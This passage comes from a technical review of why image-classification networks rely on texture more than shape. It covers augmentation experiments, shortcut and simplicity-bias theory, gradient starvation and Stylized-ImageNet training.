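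Accuracy fell each time, but this seems unlikely to explain the weaker texture bias, because among 16 ImageNet networks that the team trained with identical settings, the less accurate ones tended to have a lower shape bias. Cropping is only part of the cause of texture bias, however, since all four networks still chose texture more often than shape when trained on centre crops.

### Changing colour, sharpness and noise

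Cropping is one form of data augmentation, which randomly alters training images so that a network does not learn their accidental details. Hermann and colleagues suspected that other alterations might favour shape. Most photographs in large collections are well lit, whereas people see objects in all sorts of light. The team trained ResNet-50 with one extra alteration at a time, on half of the images. Quarter turns made no difference (a shape bias of 19.4%), and blanking out a square made little difference (21.4%). Blur raised the shape bias to 25.2%, colour distortion to 25.8% and random pixel noise to 30.7%.

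The effects added up, as the next table shows. Each row keeps all the changes in the rows above it. Shape and texture answers are percentages of all cue-conflict images, and the last two columns give top-1 accuracy.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
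| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + alterations to 75% of images | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + three times the training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

The final network usually answers by shape, although it never trained on stylised images. The number of shape answers more than tripled, so a drop in texture answers alone does not explain the higher score.

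Accuracy on sketches also rose, but not in proportion to shape bias. Colour distortion alone accounted for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches, while raising shape bias by only 6.3 points. The last three changes raised shape bias by 26 points and sketch accuracy by less than one. The early gain in accuracy may have a simpler explanation than shape, since colour distortion sometimes removes all colour and the sketches are black and white. The table is strong evidence that augmentation changes which cue a network relies on, but much weaker evidence that relying more on shape is what improves accuracy on sketches.

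Nearly all of the loss in ImageNet accuracy came with the last three changes. Hermann and colleagues describe a general trade-off between accuracy and shape bias. They found a similar trade-off when they varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Higher learning rates produced more shape bias. They suggest that large steps make training noisier, which may have a similar effect to noise in the images.

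Raising shape bias does not always lower accuracy. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained ResNet-50 on images that began blurred, grey and low in contrast, as a newborn might see them, and gradually became normal. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images, the mildest version of this schedule raised shape bias from 34% to 70% and accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. A stronger version reached 83% shape bias but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the strongest reached 90% shape bias. The network gave fewer shape answers when the same stages came in random order, so the order mattered as well as the mix of images.

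Lu and colleagues also trained networks on separate parts of the schedule. The contrast part alone produced a shape bias of 73%, against 41% for the blur part alone, and they conclude that contrast matters more than blur. However, the two are hard to separate because the contrast step deletes every frequency component whose power is below a threshold. High frequencies are usually the weakest in photographs, so this step probably also removes a lot of fine detail, as blurring does.

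### Training without labels, and other architectures

Some of ImageNet's labels seem to be hard to learn without using texture. The dataset has separate labels for many dog breeds, and similar breeds may differ more in their coats than in their outlines. Hermann and colleagues therefore tested self-supervised training, in which a network learns from a task built from the images alone, without labels. They then froze the convolutional layers and trained a new final layer on ImageNet's labels so that the network could classify objects. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, in per cent.

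| Training method | Task | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar | Give altered copies of one image similar features | 14.4 | 41.8 |
| Supervised | Name the class | 21.9 | 75.8 |
| BigBiGAN | Generate images from codes, and infer codes from images | 31.9 | 55.4 |
| Rotation | Tell by how many quarter turns an image is rotated | 32.3 | 44.4 |
| SimCLR | Match two altered copies of an image among many others | 37.0 | 69.2 |
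| Supervised, with SimCLR's augmentation | Name the class | 40.4 | 76.3 |

The rotation task may favour shape because many textures look the same whichever way up they are. SimCLR scored highest among the self-supervised methods, but a network trained on labels with SimCLR's crops, colour distortion and blur scored higher. SimCLR's advantage over ordinary supervised training therefore probably comes from the augmentation, not from the absence of labels. The network trained on labels with this augmentation also lost no ImageNet accuracy.

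Results from a second group fit this explanation. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared eight self-supervised ResNet-50s with 24 networks trained on labels. Most of the self-supervised networks had a strong texture bias. The three SimCLR networks classified images by texture in 58 to 61% of their decisions, about as often as the label-trained Inception-V3.

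Changing the architecture also had modest effects. Hermann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with every convolution replaced by local attention, which weights nearby positions by their content. Its shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. Three CORnet models, designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored between 14.9% and 36.7%. Among the 16 networks trained with identical settings, more accurate ones gave more shape answers, but the number of texture answers did not reliably rise or fall with accuracy. Using the REFINED-BIAS images, which each contain either a shape cue or a texture cue, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate networks made more use of both.

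### Whether shape is missing or unused

A network that classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant may not encode the cat's shape, or it may encode the shape without using it in its final layers. To test which, Hermann and colleagues froze ImageNet-trained networks and recorded the activity of one layer at a time on the cue-conflict images. They then trained a linear classifier to predict either the shape or the texture from that activity, where chance accuracy was 6.25%.

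Using activations from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier correctly identified the shape in 77.9% of images and the texture in 65.6%. Using the layer just before ResNet-50's averaging step, it identified the shape in 66.2% and the texture in 80.9%. That ResNet-50's own output matched the shape class for only 15.7% of images. Shape became harder to decode after ResNet-50's averaging step, which discards positions, and in AlexNet's final, fully connected layers. Much of the shape information therefore reaches the late layers without determining the network's output.

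However, being able to decode a feature from a network does not show that the network has learned to recognise it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) decoded both the large and the small letters of Navon figures from an AlexNet with random weights. Accuracy at the last convolutional layer was above 60%, where chance was 4.3%. The linear classifiers were also trained on cue-conflict images, while the networks' own final layers were trained only on photographs. This difference in training may explain some of the gap between 66.2% and 15.7%.

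Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how many units represent each cue. They redrew photographs in the style of five textures and formed two kinds of pairs. A shape pair is one photograph in two textures, and a texture pair is two different objects in the same texture. A unit that responds to horse-like outlines should have similar values for both images of a horse, whatever their textures. For each unit, they compared its activity $u$ on the first image of a pair with its activity $v$ on the second. Across many pairs, the correlation is the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations:

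$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(u, v)}{\sigma_u\,\sigma_v}$$

They added up the correlations for shape pairs and for texture pairs, then used the two totals to divide the layer's units between shape, texture and a remainder. In the last stage of ResNet-50, this assigned 349 of the 2,048 units to shape and 692 to texture. Shape's share rose from 12.5% in the first stage to 17.0% in the last, while texture's fell from 42.2% to 33.8%. In AlexNet, shape's share dropped again in the fully connected layers, from 21.7% to 18.0%, which agrees with the decoding results.

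The count of 349 shape units in ResNet-50 probably overstates how much global shape the network encodes. Even BagNet-9, which sees only 9-pixel patches, has 276 shape units by this method, about four fifths as many. The two images in a shape pair come from the same photograph, so they share every small contour as well as the outline. Islam and colleagues also caution that the absolute numbers depend on the method's settings, though comparisons between networks are safer.

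In a second test, they trained a small add-on network to mark the object's pixels using only the frozen features of the last layer. They scored it by dividing the area shared by the marked and true regions by the total area the two cover, then averaging over categories. Features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 gave a score of 79.8%, compared with 82.2% for a ResNet-50 trained end to end on the task and 58.0% for one with random weights. The ImageNet features therefore contain nearly all the information needed to trace an object in a photograph, and the network had acquired most of it within the first 10 of 90 passes through the training data.

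This ability seems to depend on surface texture, though. When the test images were stylised, the ImageNet-trained network scored 45.7%. When the add-on also had to name the category of each pixel, it scored 61.6% on photographs and 8.5% on stylised images. An add-on can find a dog's outline by noticing where the fur stops, but that would not help once stylisation has removed the fur texture.

The number of units that encode a cue also doesn't show how much a network's answers depend on that cue. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks to report two properties of a string of zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits had an odd sum. The networks learned to report both perfectly, yet the easy property accounted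 for far more of the variation in their internal activity. Teaching the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Lampinen and colleagues note in *Representation biases* (2025) that other researchers have observed similar imbalances in larger networks trained on more natural data. So ResNet-50 may have twice as many units for texture as for shape partly because texture is simpler to compute.

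### When two cues predict the same label

In real photographs, shape and texture usually indicate the same class, and nobody knows exactly how reliable each is. Hermann and Lampinen built images in which they could control how reliably each feature predicted the class. Each image contained one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and tilt. The textures were fine enough to identify within a square 10 pixels wide. They first tested how well a linear classifier could decode each feature from untrained networks. Colour was easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

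They then trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images in which two of the properties always went together, so that either was enough to predict the label. When shape and colour went together, colour remained almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, and shape became harder to decode from some layers than before training. When shape and texture went together, the networks kept shape and partly lost texture. In both cases, the networks favoured the property that was easier to decode before training.

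Surprisingly, when shape determined the label and texture was only partly correlated with shape, training suppressed texture about as much as when the two were uncorrelated. This changed only once shape and texture agreed in about 90% of images.

A simpler experiment tested whether networks can favor an easy cue over a more reliable hard one. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. One half of each string contained the easy cue, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained the hard cue, which requires combining digits in a nonlinear way. The hard cue was right 90% of the time, and the team varied the reliability of the easy one. To measure how much a trained network relied on each cue, they tested it on strings where the other cue was random. When the easy cue was right 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more than on the hard one, which made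 them less accurate than the training data allowed.

This is a plausible explanation for the texture bias of networks trained on ImageNet. A cat's fur may be easier to extract than its outline, which changes with every pose, and cropping makes the outline less reliable. A network could then learn to depend on fur even if outlines predicted the class better in whole photographs. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) later described the same trade-off in terms of a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the class) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it).

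The account still needs a direct test on photographs. In the artificial images, networks favored shape over texture, the opposite of the usual result on ImageNet. This is good evidence that convolutional networks have no fixed preference for texture. But the shapes were simple, rigid and always fully in view, so the experiment does not establish that texture is the easier cue in ImageNet. The rule that networks keep whatever is easiest to decode before training also rests on comparisons of only two pairs of visual properties.

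### Labels or photographs

Together, the training experiments suggest that the data, and augmentation in particular, has the largest influence on texture bias. They do not show whether ImageNet's fine-grained labels cause the bias or whether the photographs would produce it under any labels.

Texture helps with fine distinctions. In *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with a self-supervised method that penalised them for producing similar features for a photograph and a jumble of its patches. The jumble keeps colours and textures such as fur but loses the shape, so a heavier penalty produced a higher shape bias. At one setting, accuracy at identifying a dog's breed fell from 72.9% to 67.6%, while accuracy at recognising it as a dog hardly changed (97.8% and 97.7%). Accuracy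 over all 100 classes fell by only 2.3 points, and accuracy on sketches rose by 5.8.

Texture can help a network tell breeds apart, but a network can develop a texture bias without fine-grained labels. Lu and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ecoset images with 565 everyday categories instead of breeds, and its shape bias was still only 34%. This is higher than the usual score on ImageNet, but it is unclear whether the broad labels are the reason, because Lu and colleagues also avoided small crops and added blur even in the ordinary training. Both changes raised shape bias in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues.

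Self-supervised networks provide further evidence, although their final layers were trained on ImageNet's labels. Hermann and colleagues avoided this problem in a supplementary test that compared features directly. For each cue-conflict image, they found the five others with the most similar features and checked whether these shared its shape or its texture. In a ResNet-50 trained on rotations without class labels, the neighbours matched the texture for 42.7% of images and the shape for 3.3%. For BigBiGAN, the figures were 34.9% for texture and 15.9% for shape. A ResNet-50 can therefore learn features dominated by texture from the photographs alone. In AlexNet, the rotation task produced nearly equal figures, 10.2% for texture and 13.4% for shape, so the result also depends on the architecture.

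A more direct test would train the same network twice on the same ImageNet photographs, with identical crops and other alterations, once with the original labels and once with all the dog breeds merged into a single "dog" label. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 16 broad ImageNet categories, but used them to study learning rates and did not compare them with networks trained on fine-grained labels.

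## Theory of why surface cues win and how they fail

The training experiments identify what strengthens or weakens a texture bias. Whether that bias explains failures on unfamiliar images is a separate matter, and the usual explanation rests on three premises:

1. In the training images, texture predicts the class.
2. Training produces a network that relies on texture more than on shape.
3. The new images break the link between texture and class, while shape still indicates the class.

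If all three hold, the network's accuracy falls on the new images, and a network that relied on shape would lose less.

BagNets and the frequency experiments support the first premise, that surface cues can be enough for classification, since networks given only small patches or fine detail still recognise many ImageNet classes. Conflict tests and removal tests address the second, that networks rely on those cues, and training experiments address why they do. None of these experiments addresses the third, that the test images change surface cues but preserve shape, because it concerns the images and not the network. This premise holds for Stylized-ImageNet by design and roughly for sketches. It is doubtful for French shop fronts, whose shapes also differ from American ones, and for fog, which mainly damages coarse structure. Testing the conclusion requires experiments that change only a network's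 reliance on shape.

### An illustration with two cues

A small example with invented numbers shows how the argument works and where it can fail. Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1, equally often. A shape cue $s$ agrees with the label in 90% of images and a texture cue $t$ in 95%, independently of each other once the label is fixed. The best possible rule adds up the evidence from both cues as log-odds:

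$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid s,t)}{P(y=-1\mid s,t)} = s\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} + t\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.20\,s + 2.94\,t$$

The rule outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The cues disagree in 14% of images (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95), and in those images the rule always follows texture because texture has the larger weight. The table compares this rule with one that uses shape alone.

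| Condition | Best training rule | Shape-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training: shape 90%, texture 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Texture becomes uninformative (50%) | 50% | 90% |
| Shape drops to 60%, texture holds | 95% | 60% |
| Texture is absent ($t = 0$) | 90% | 90% |

An ideal learner can therefore have a shape bias of 0%. A low score on the cue-conflict test is not by itself evidence of a flaw in the network or its training, because training favors the cue that is more reliable in the training data.

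The benefit of relying on shape also depends on which cue the shift damages. The argument from texture bias is about the case in the second row. In the third row, the new images distort outlines but leave surfaces intact, and the shape-only rule loses 30 points while the texture-following rule loses none.

In the last row, texture is missing rather than misleading, so the best rule uses shape. Real networks often lose accuracy when a filter removes texture. They may never have learned the shape cue well, or they may treat a smooth surface as evidence for some other class.

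### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, placed texture bias in a larger family of failures. They sort decision rules by how far they generalise. Some rules fit only the training images. Shortcuts also work on new images from the same distribution, but fail when the distribution changes. A few rules keep working even then.

Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the objects moved. Tests on images with the old layout could not have revealed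 this. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its filters respond in the same way everywhere. Architecture therefore influences which rule a network learns, and Geirhos and colleagues also list the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method as influences.

One objection is that the definition depends on what people want. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the "intended" solution is in the eye of the beholder. Texture is a shortcut if the task is to recognise animals, but not if it is to sort fabrics. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns a problem outside vision, offers a definition without intentions. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part such that

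$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}$$

The spurious part adds information about the label in training but none in deployment. In the two-cue example, texture is spurious if it becomes uninformative in deployment. If shape became uninformative instead, shape would be the spurious cue, even with the same network and training images. Identifying a shortcut from the training data therefore requires an assumption about where the network will be used.

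A second difficulty is circularity. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks always learn the easiest solution, but this predicts nothing unless we can measure ease before seeing what the network learned. They name developing such a measure as an open task.

### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as well as the cue allows. If one class has high values and the other has low values, one piece is enough to separate them. If the classes alternate in five bands, which they call a 5-slab, the boundary needs four pieces.

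Researchers proved a result for a network with one hidden layer, where two inputs each predict the class perfectly and the rest are noise. A single threshold on the first input separates the classes, while the second input has three bands of values that alternate between the classes. After a short period of training, the weights on the first input exceed those on the second by a factor that grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The weights on the second input hardly move from their random starting values.

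Experiments with larger networks gave equally extreme results. To measure how much a network relied on a cue, Shah and colleagues replaced that cue's values with values from randomly chosen examples. Scrambling the one simple cue this way reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex cues, as many as 249, made no difference. In an image version, each picture showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. ResNet-50 and three other convolutional networks used only the digit, although GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to use the photographs.

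Those networks lost nothing in training by ignoring a redundant cue. In a further test, the simple cue predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of several 7-slab cues always predicted it. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple cue alone and scored about 95% on test data. The same networks reached 100% when the simple cue was removed. This goes beyond the two-cue example, because an ideal learner would have used a 7-slab cue instead.

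In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues conjecture that spurious cues in real data tend to be simple, which would explain failures outside the training distribution. The paper's anonymous reviewers disputed this argument in reviews published by NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. One pointed out that it is always possible to construct a dataset on which a learner with a given bias fails, so the paper's datasets would have to resemble real ones. Another objected to the word "explains". A third suggested that the loss function, rather than the optimiser, might be responsible.

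The gap is especially wide for texture. Shah and colleagues knew the number of straight pieces only because they built the data, and nobody has counted them for fur or for outlines. Hermann and Lampinen found that shape was easier to decode than texture from untrained networks. Which cue is easy also varies with the kind of image. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 to detect tumours in infrared images of prostate tissue. They attribute the network's poor performance to simplicity bias, but colour (the infrared spectrum) accounted for 79% of its measured sensitivity to cues and texture for 1%. Networks may well have a simplicity bias that does not favour texture.

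Later theory has made the idea more precise. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gave a rigorous definition of a feature and established the bias for such networks. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A learner pays once to describe its rule and then pays, for each training example, to correct the rule's errors. With $n$ examples and a rule $h$, the total is

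$$L(h) + n \cdot (\text{average cost per label given } h)$$

Suppose a simple rule is right 90% of the time and a complex one 95%. Specifying the labels then takes 0.469 bits per image with the simple rule and 0.286 with the complex one. If the complex rule itself takes 900 more bits to describe, the simple rule gives the shorter total description until there are about 4,900 images, after which the complex rule does. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks followed the predicted sequence on a partly synthetic benchmark.

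According to the compression account, more data can remove a network's preference for a weak shortcut, but it can also lead the network to adopt complex cues that are unreliable outside the training distribution. Shah and colleagues' networks, however, did not switch to the better cue, even with enough data to learn it on its own. The compression account also gives no reason to expect a network to abandon texture if texture is the better predictor in the training set.

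### Gradient starvation

A different explanation looks at the training signal. The standard loss for classification, cross-entropy, is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for two classes, where the margin $m$ is the network's score in favour of the correct class. The size of the correction that an image contributes is

$$\left|\frac{d}{dm}\log(1+e^{-m})\right| = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Before training, $m = 0$ and the factor is 0.5. If the network then learns to detect fur and gets a margin of 4 on a photograph of a cat, the factor drops to 0.018. Every weight that might have helped detect the cat's outline now receives a correction about 28 times smaller from that photograph. The outline is as informative as before, but learning it would barely reduce the loss on that photograph.

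*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the name gradient starvation for frequent features that slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a general form. Let $s_1$ be the strength of one feature and $z_2^*$ the trained network's response to another. The first feature starves the second if

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

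so that strengthening one feature weakens the response to the other. They proved that this happens when the first feature is the stronger one and the two are slightly coupled, meaning that they occur in the same examples. The proof covers two features, two classes and very wide networks, which behave almost like linear functions of their weights.

Their best-known demonstration, Coloured MNIST, is weaker evidence than it appears. The task is to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time. Colour matches the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test set. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test, while one trained on greyscale digits scored 73.0% on the test. But colour was the better predictor in training, so the ideal learner from the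 two-cue example would also have relied on it and failed in the same way.

The remedy Pezeshki and colleagues tested is better evidence for the mechanism. They replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which stops the margin from growing so far that the corrections vanish. Test accuracy on Coloured MNIST rose to 68.4%. The network still learned colour, but it also learned the digits and gave them more influence. On photographs of faces, where blond men made up 0.85% of the training images, a variant of the method raised hair-colour accuracy for the worst-served group from 40% to 83%. They tuned every method on the Coloured MNIST test environment, and acknowledge that this is not possible in general.

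Gradient starvation occurs only when a cue is nearly always right. In the two-cue example, texture is wrong in 5% of images, and those images keep producing large corrections that favour shape. Pezeshki and colleagues add that starvation can help when the strong features still hold in the test data, because a network that ignores weak features is less likely to overfit.

Theorists disagree about the optimiser's role. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each correction from a few examples. The true rule depends on whether two inputs differ, but a simpler cue also predicts the label, competes with the true one and eventually suppresses it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) derives nearly the opposite result, that training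 on all the data at once favours shortcuts while training on small batches favours core features. The two analyses use different models, so both may be valid. But the second result does not seem to hold in general, because Shah and colleagues trained with small batches and found an extreme preference for the simple cue. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead attributes simplicity bias to the network's design and reports that it exists even with random weights.

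*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on data with and without a shortcut to locate where in the network the failure arises. Shallow layers contribute to the failure mainly by encoding the spurious cue, and deep layers mainly by losing the core one, though the balance varied with dataset and architecture. This fits the earlier finding that shape remains readable until the late layers of ImageNet-trained networks.

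### Predictivity and availability

Starvation theory uses a single number, strength, for each feature. Hermann and colleagues object that this number combines how well the feature predicts the label (its predictivity) with how easily it can be extracted (its availability). The two-cue example has only predictivity. To study both, they generated data from a core feature and a shortcut feature whose predictivity they could set exactly. They made a feature more available by scaling up its values, so that it caused larger changes in the input.

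Their measure of shortcut bias compares the network with an ideal classifier:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{ideal}}$$

A network that relies on texture only as much as the training data justify scores zero on this measure. The ordinary shape bias score doesn't adjust for what the training data justify. In the experiments, networks relied more on the more available feature when both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and sometimes even when it was less predictive. The bias was larger in deeper networks and small in networks without nonlinear units.

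A mathematical analysis of two-layer networks supports the last result. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the factors that multiply the two features, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ measure how far apart the classes lie on each feature, so that a larger $\mu$ means higher predictivity. If $\zeta_i$ is the network's sensitivity to a change in the availability of feature $i$, and $C$ is a positive quantity, then for a network with ReLU units (which set negative sums to zero)

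$$|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2| = C\,(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)$$

The network depends more on whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$. A predictivity of 95% gives $\mu = 1.64$, and 90% gives $\mu = 1.28$. A texture cue that is right 90% of the time would therefore outweigh a shape cue that is right 95% of the time once its values were about 1.3 times as large. In a linear network the difference is always zero.

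The formula gives the direction of the bias but is a poor guide to its size. The difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative (the first eight are zero), and the derivation uses several approximations. The experiments are better evidence that the effect matters. In one, ResNet-18 classified images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square. It favoured the larger object even when that object's colour was the less reliable cue. Hermann and colleagues suggest that backgrounds and textures may also be highly available because they cover so many pixels.

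They also tested classifiers on photographs of land birds and water birds against natural backgrounds, where the bird itself predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy. This intervention is the strongest evidence for availability in natural images, although it concerns backgrounds, not texture.

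Availability is still hard to measure separately from predictivity. For the bird photographs, Hermann and colleagues inferred it from the part of the model's reliance on a feature that predictivity could not explain. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures it more directly, from the patterns that a very wide network learns fastest. But this measure also rose when the shortcut became more predictive, so it did not cleanly separate the two properties, and it could miss a shortcut when the data contained several. Without such measurements for texture and shape in ImageNet, it is unknown how much of the texture bias an ideal learner would share.

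### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Some useful cues are invisible to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to the pixels:

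$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 images imperceptibly until a trained network assigned each one to another class, chosen at random. They then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. Yet a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training.

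In a stricter version, each original class always received the same wrong label, so every visible cue predicted the wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for chance. The network must have learned some of the invisible patterns even though the visible ones also predicted its training labels.

This result supports a general form of the first premise, that photographs contain predictive information people do not use, and that training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using that information. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use this information if they could see it.

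The main dispute is over how much the experiment explains. Ilyas and colleagues note that a little visible information may have leaked into the randomly relabelled images, though leakage would lower accuracy in the stricter version. They also accept that some adversarial changes do not involve useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are less strange than they look because they are small patterns entangled with visible, robust ones.

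Non-robust features differ from texture. A tiger's stripes, for example, are visible and survive tiny changes to the pixels, so a network can rely heavily on robust texture. Making a network resist adversarial changes therefore does not necessarily make it classify by shape.

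## Methods that make a classifier rely more on shape

If networks rely on surface cues because they predict the class well and are easy to extract, weakening either property should push a network towards shape. Most methods for raising shape bias either make texture uninformative in the training images or make it harder for the network to use. Testing whether relying on shape causes robustness requires a network that does rely on shape, which a high cue-conflict score does not guarantee.

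### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues made texture uninformative by redoing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. They used adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which Xun Huang and Serge Belongie published in 2017, because it was faster than the style transfer method of Gatys and colleagues. That method adjusts the pixels of each image step by step, which would have taken far too long for more than a million photographs.

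AdaIN passes the photograph and the painting through a trained network once. Let $x$ be one of the photograph's feature maps and $y$ the painting's corresponding map, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ taken over all positions. The method gives the photograph's map the mean and spread of the painting's:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

A second network then turns the adjusted maps back into an image. For example, if the photograph's map has the values (1, 3, 1, 3), with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the painting's map has mean 10 and standard deviation 4, the new values are (6, 14, 6, 14). The high values stay in the same positions, which preserves the photograph's layout, but the mean and standard deviation now come from the painting. AdaIN describes style more crudely than a Gram matrix because it ignores which features occur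 together.

The newer method was chosen partly for its speed and partly because the cue-conflict test images came from the older one, so a network could not score well merely by getting used to the artefacts of one technique. Kihara and colleagues still object that the test images are close to what such a network sees in training. They have a point, because both methods cover the whole picture, including the background, with an unrelated texture.

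To check that local cues were gone, Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets on the stylised images. The version limited to 9-pixel patches reached 10.0% top-5 accuracy on these images, while an unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. The same 9-pixel version reached 70.0% on ordinary photographs, so fine surface detail no longer identifies the class once images are stylised. But the version with 33-pixel patches still reached 48.9% on stylised images, probably because patches of that size can contain an eye or a beak. A network trained on stylised images therefore has to use larger structures, but not necessarily the whole outline.

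After training on stylised images, a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. On ordinary photographs, its top-1 accuracy was 60.2%, down from 76.1%, and its top-5 accuracy was 82.6%. Geirhos and colleagues took the top-5 result as a sign that features learned from stylised images transfer well to photographs. However, the network had already been trained on ImageNet photographs, because starting from those weights worked better than starting from scratch.

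### Which network has the gains

Geirhos and colleagues found the best-known benefits in two further networks. They trained the first for 45 passes through a combined set of photographs and stylised images. To make the second, which they called Shape-ResNet, they took the first and trained it for another 60 passes on photographs alone. They also built an object detector from each network and tested it on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs in which people have drawn a box around each object. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, counting a predicted box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half.

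| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet top-1 (%) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 22 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Stylised images | 81 | 60.2 | 70.6 |
| Both | not reported | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Both, then photographs | not reported | 76.7 | 75.1 |

The network with the measured shape bias lost 16 points on ImageNet and detected objects no better than the ordinary one. The gains in accuracy and detection came from other networks, and the paper reports no shape-bias score for the two that improved detection.

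A ResNet-34 that Kihara and colleagues retrained on equal numbers of photographs and stylised images gives an idea of what joint training does. Its shape bias rose from 21.2% to 42.8%, which is still texture-biased by the usual definition. Fine-tuning on photographs makes texture predictive again, so it should lower shape bias. In the original experiment, fine-tuning also moved the network's corruption error part of the way back to that of the ordinary ResNet-50, but the detection score rose from 74.0 to 75.1.

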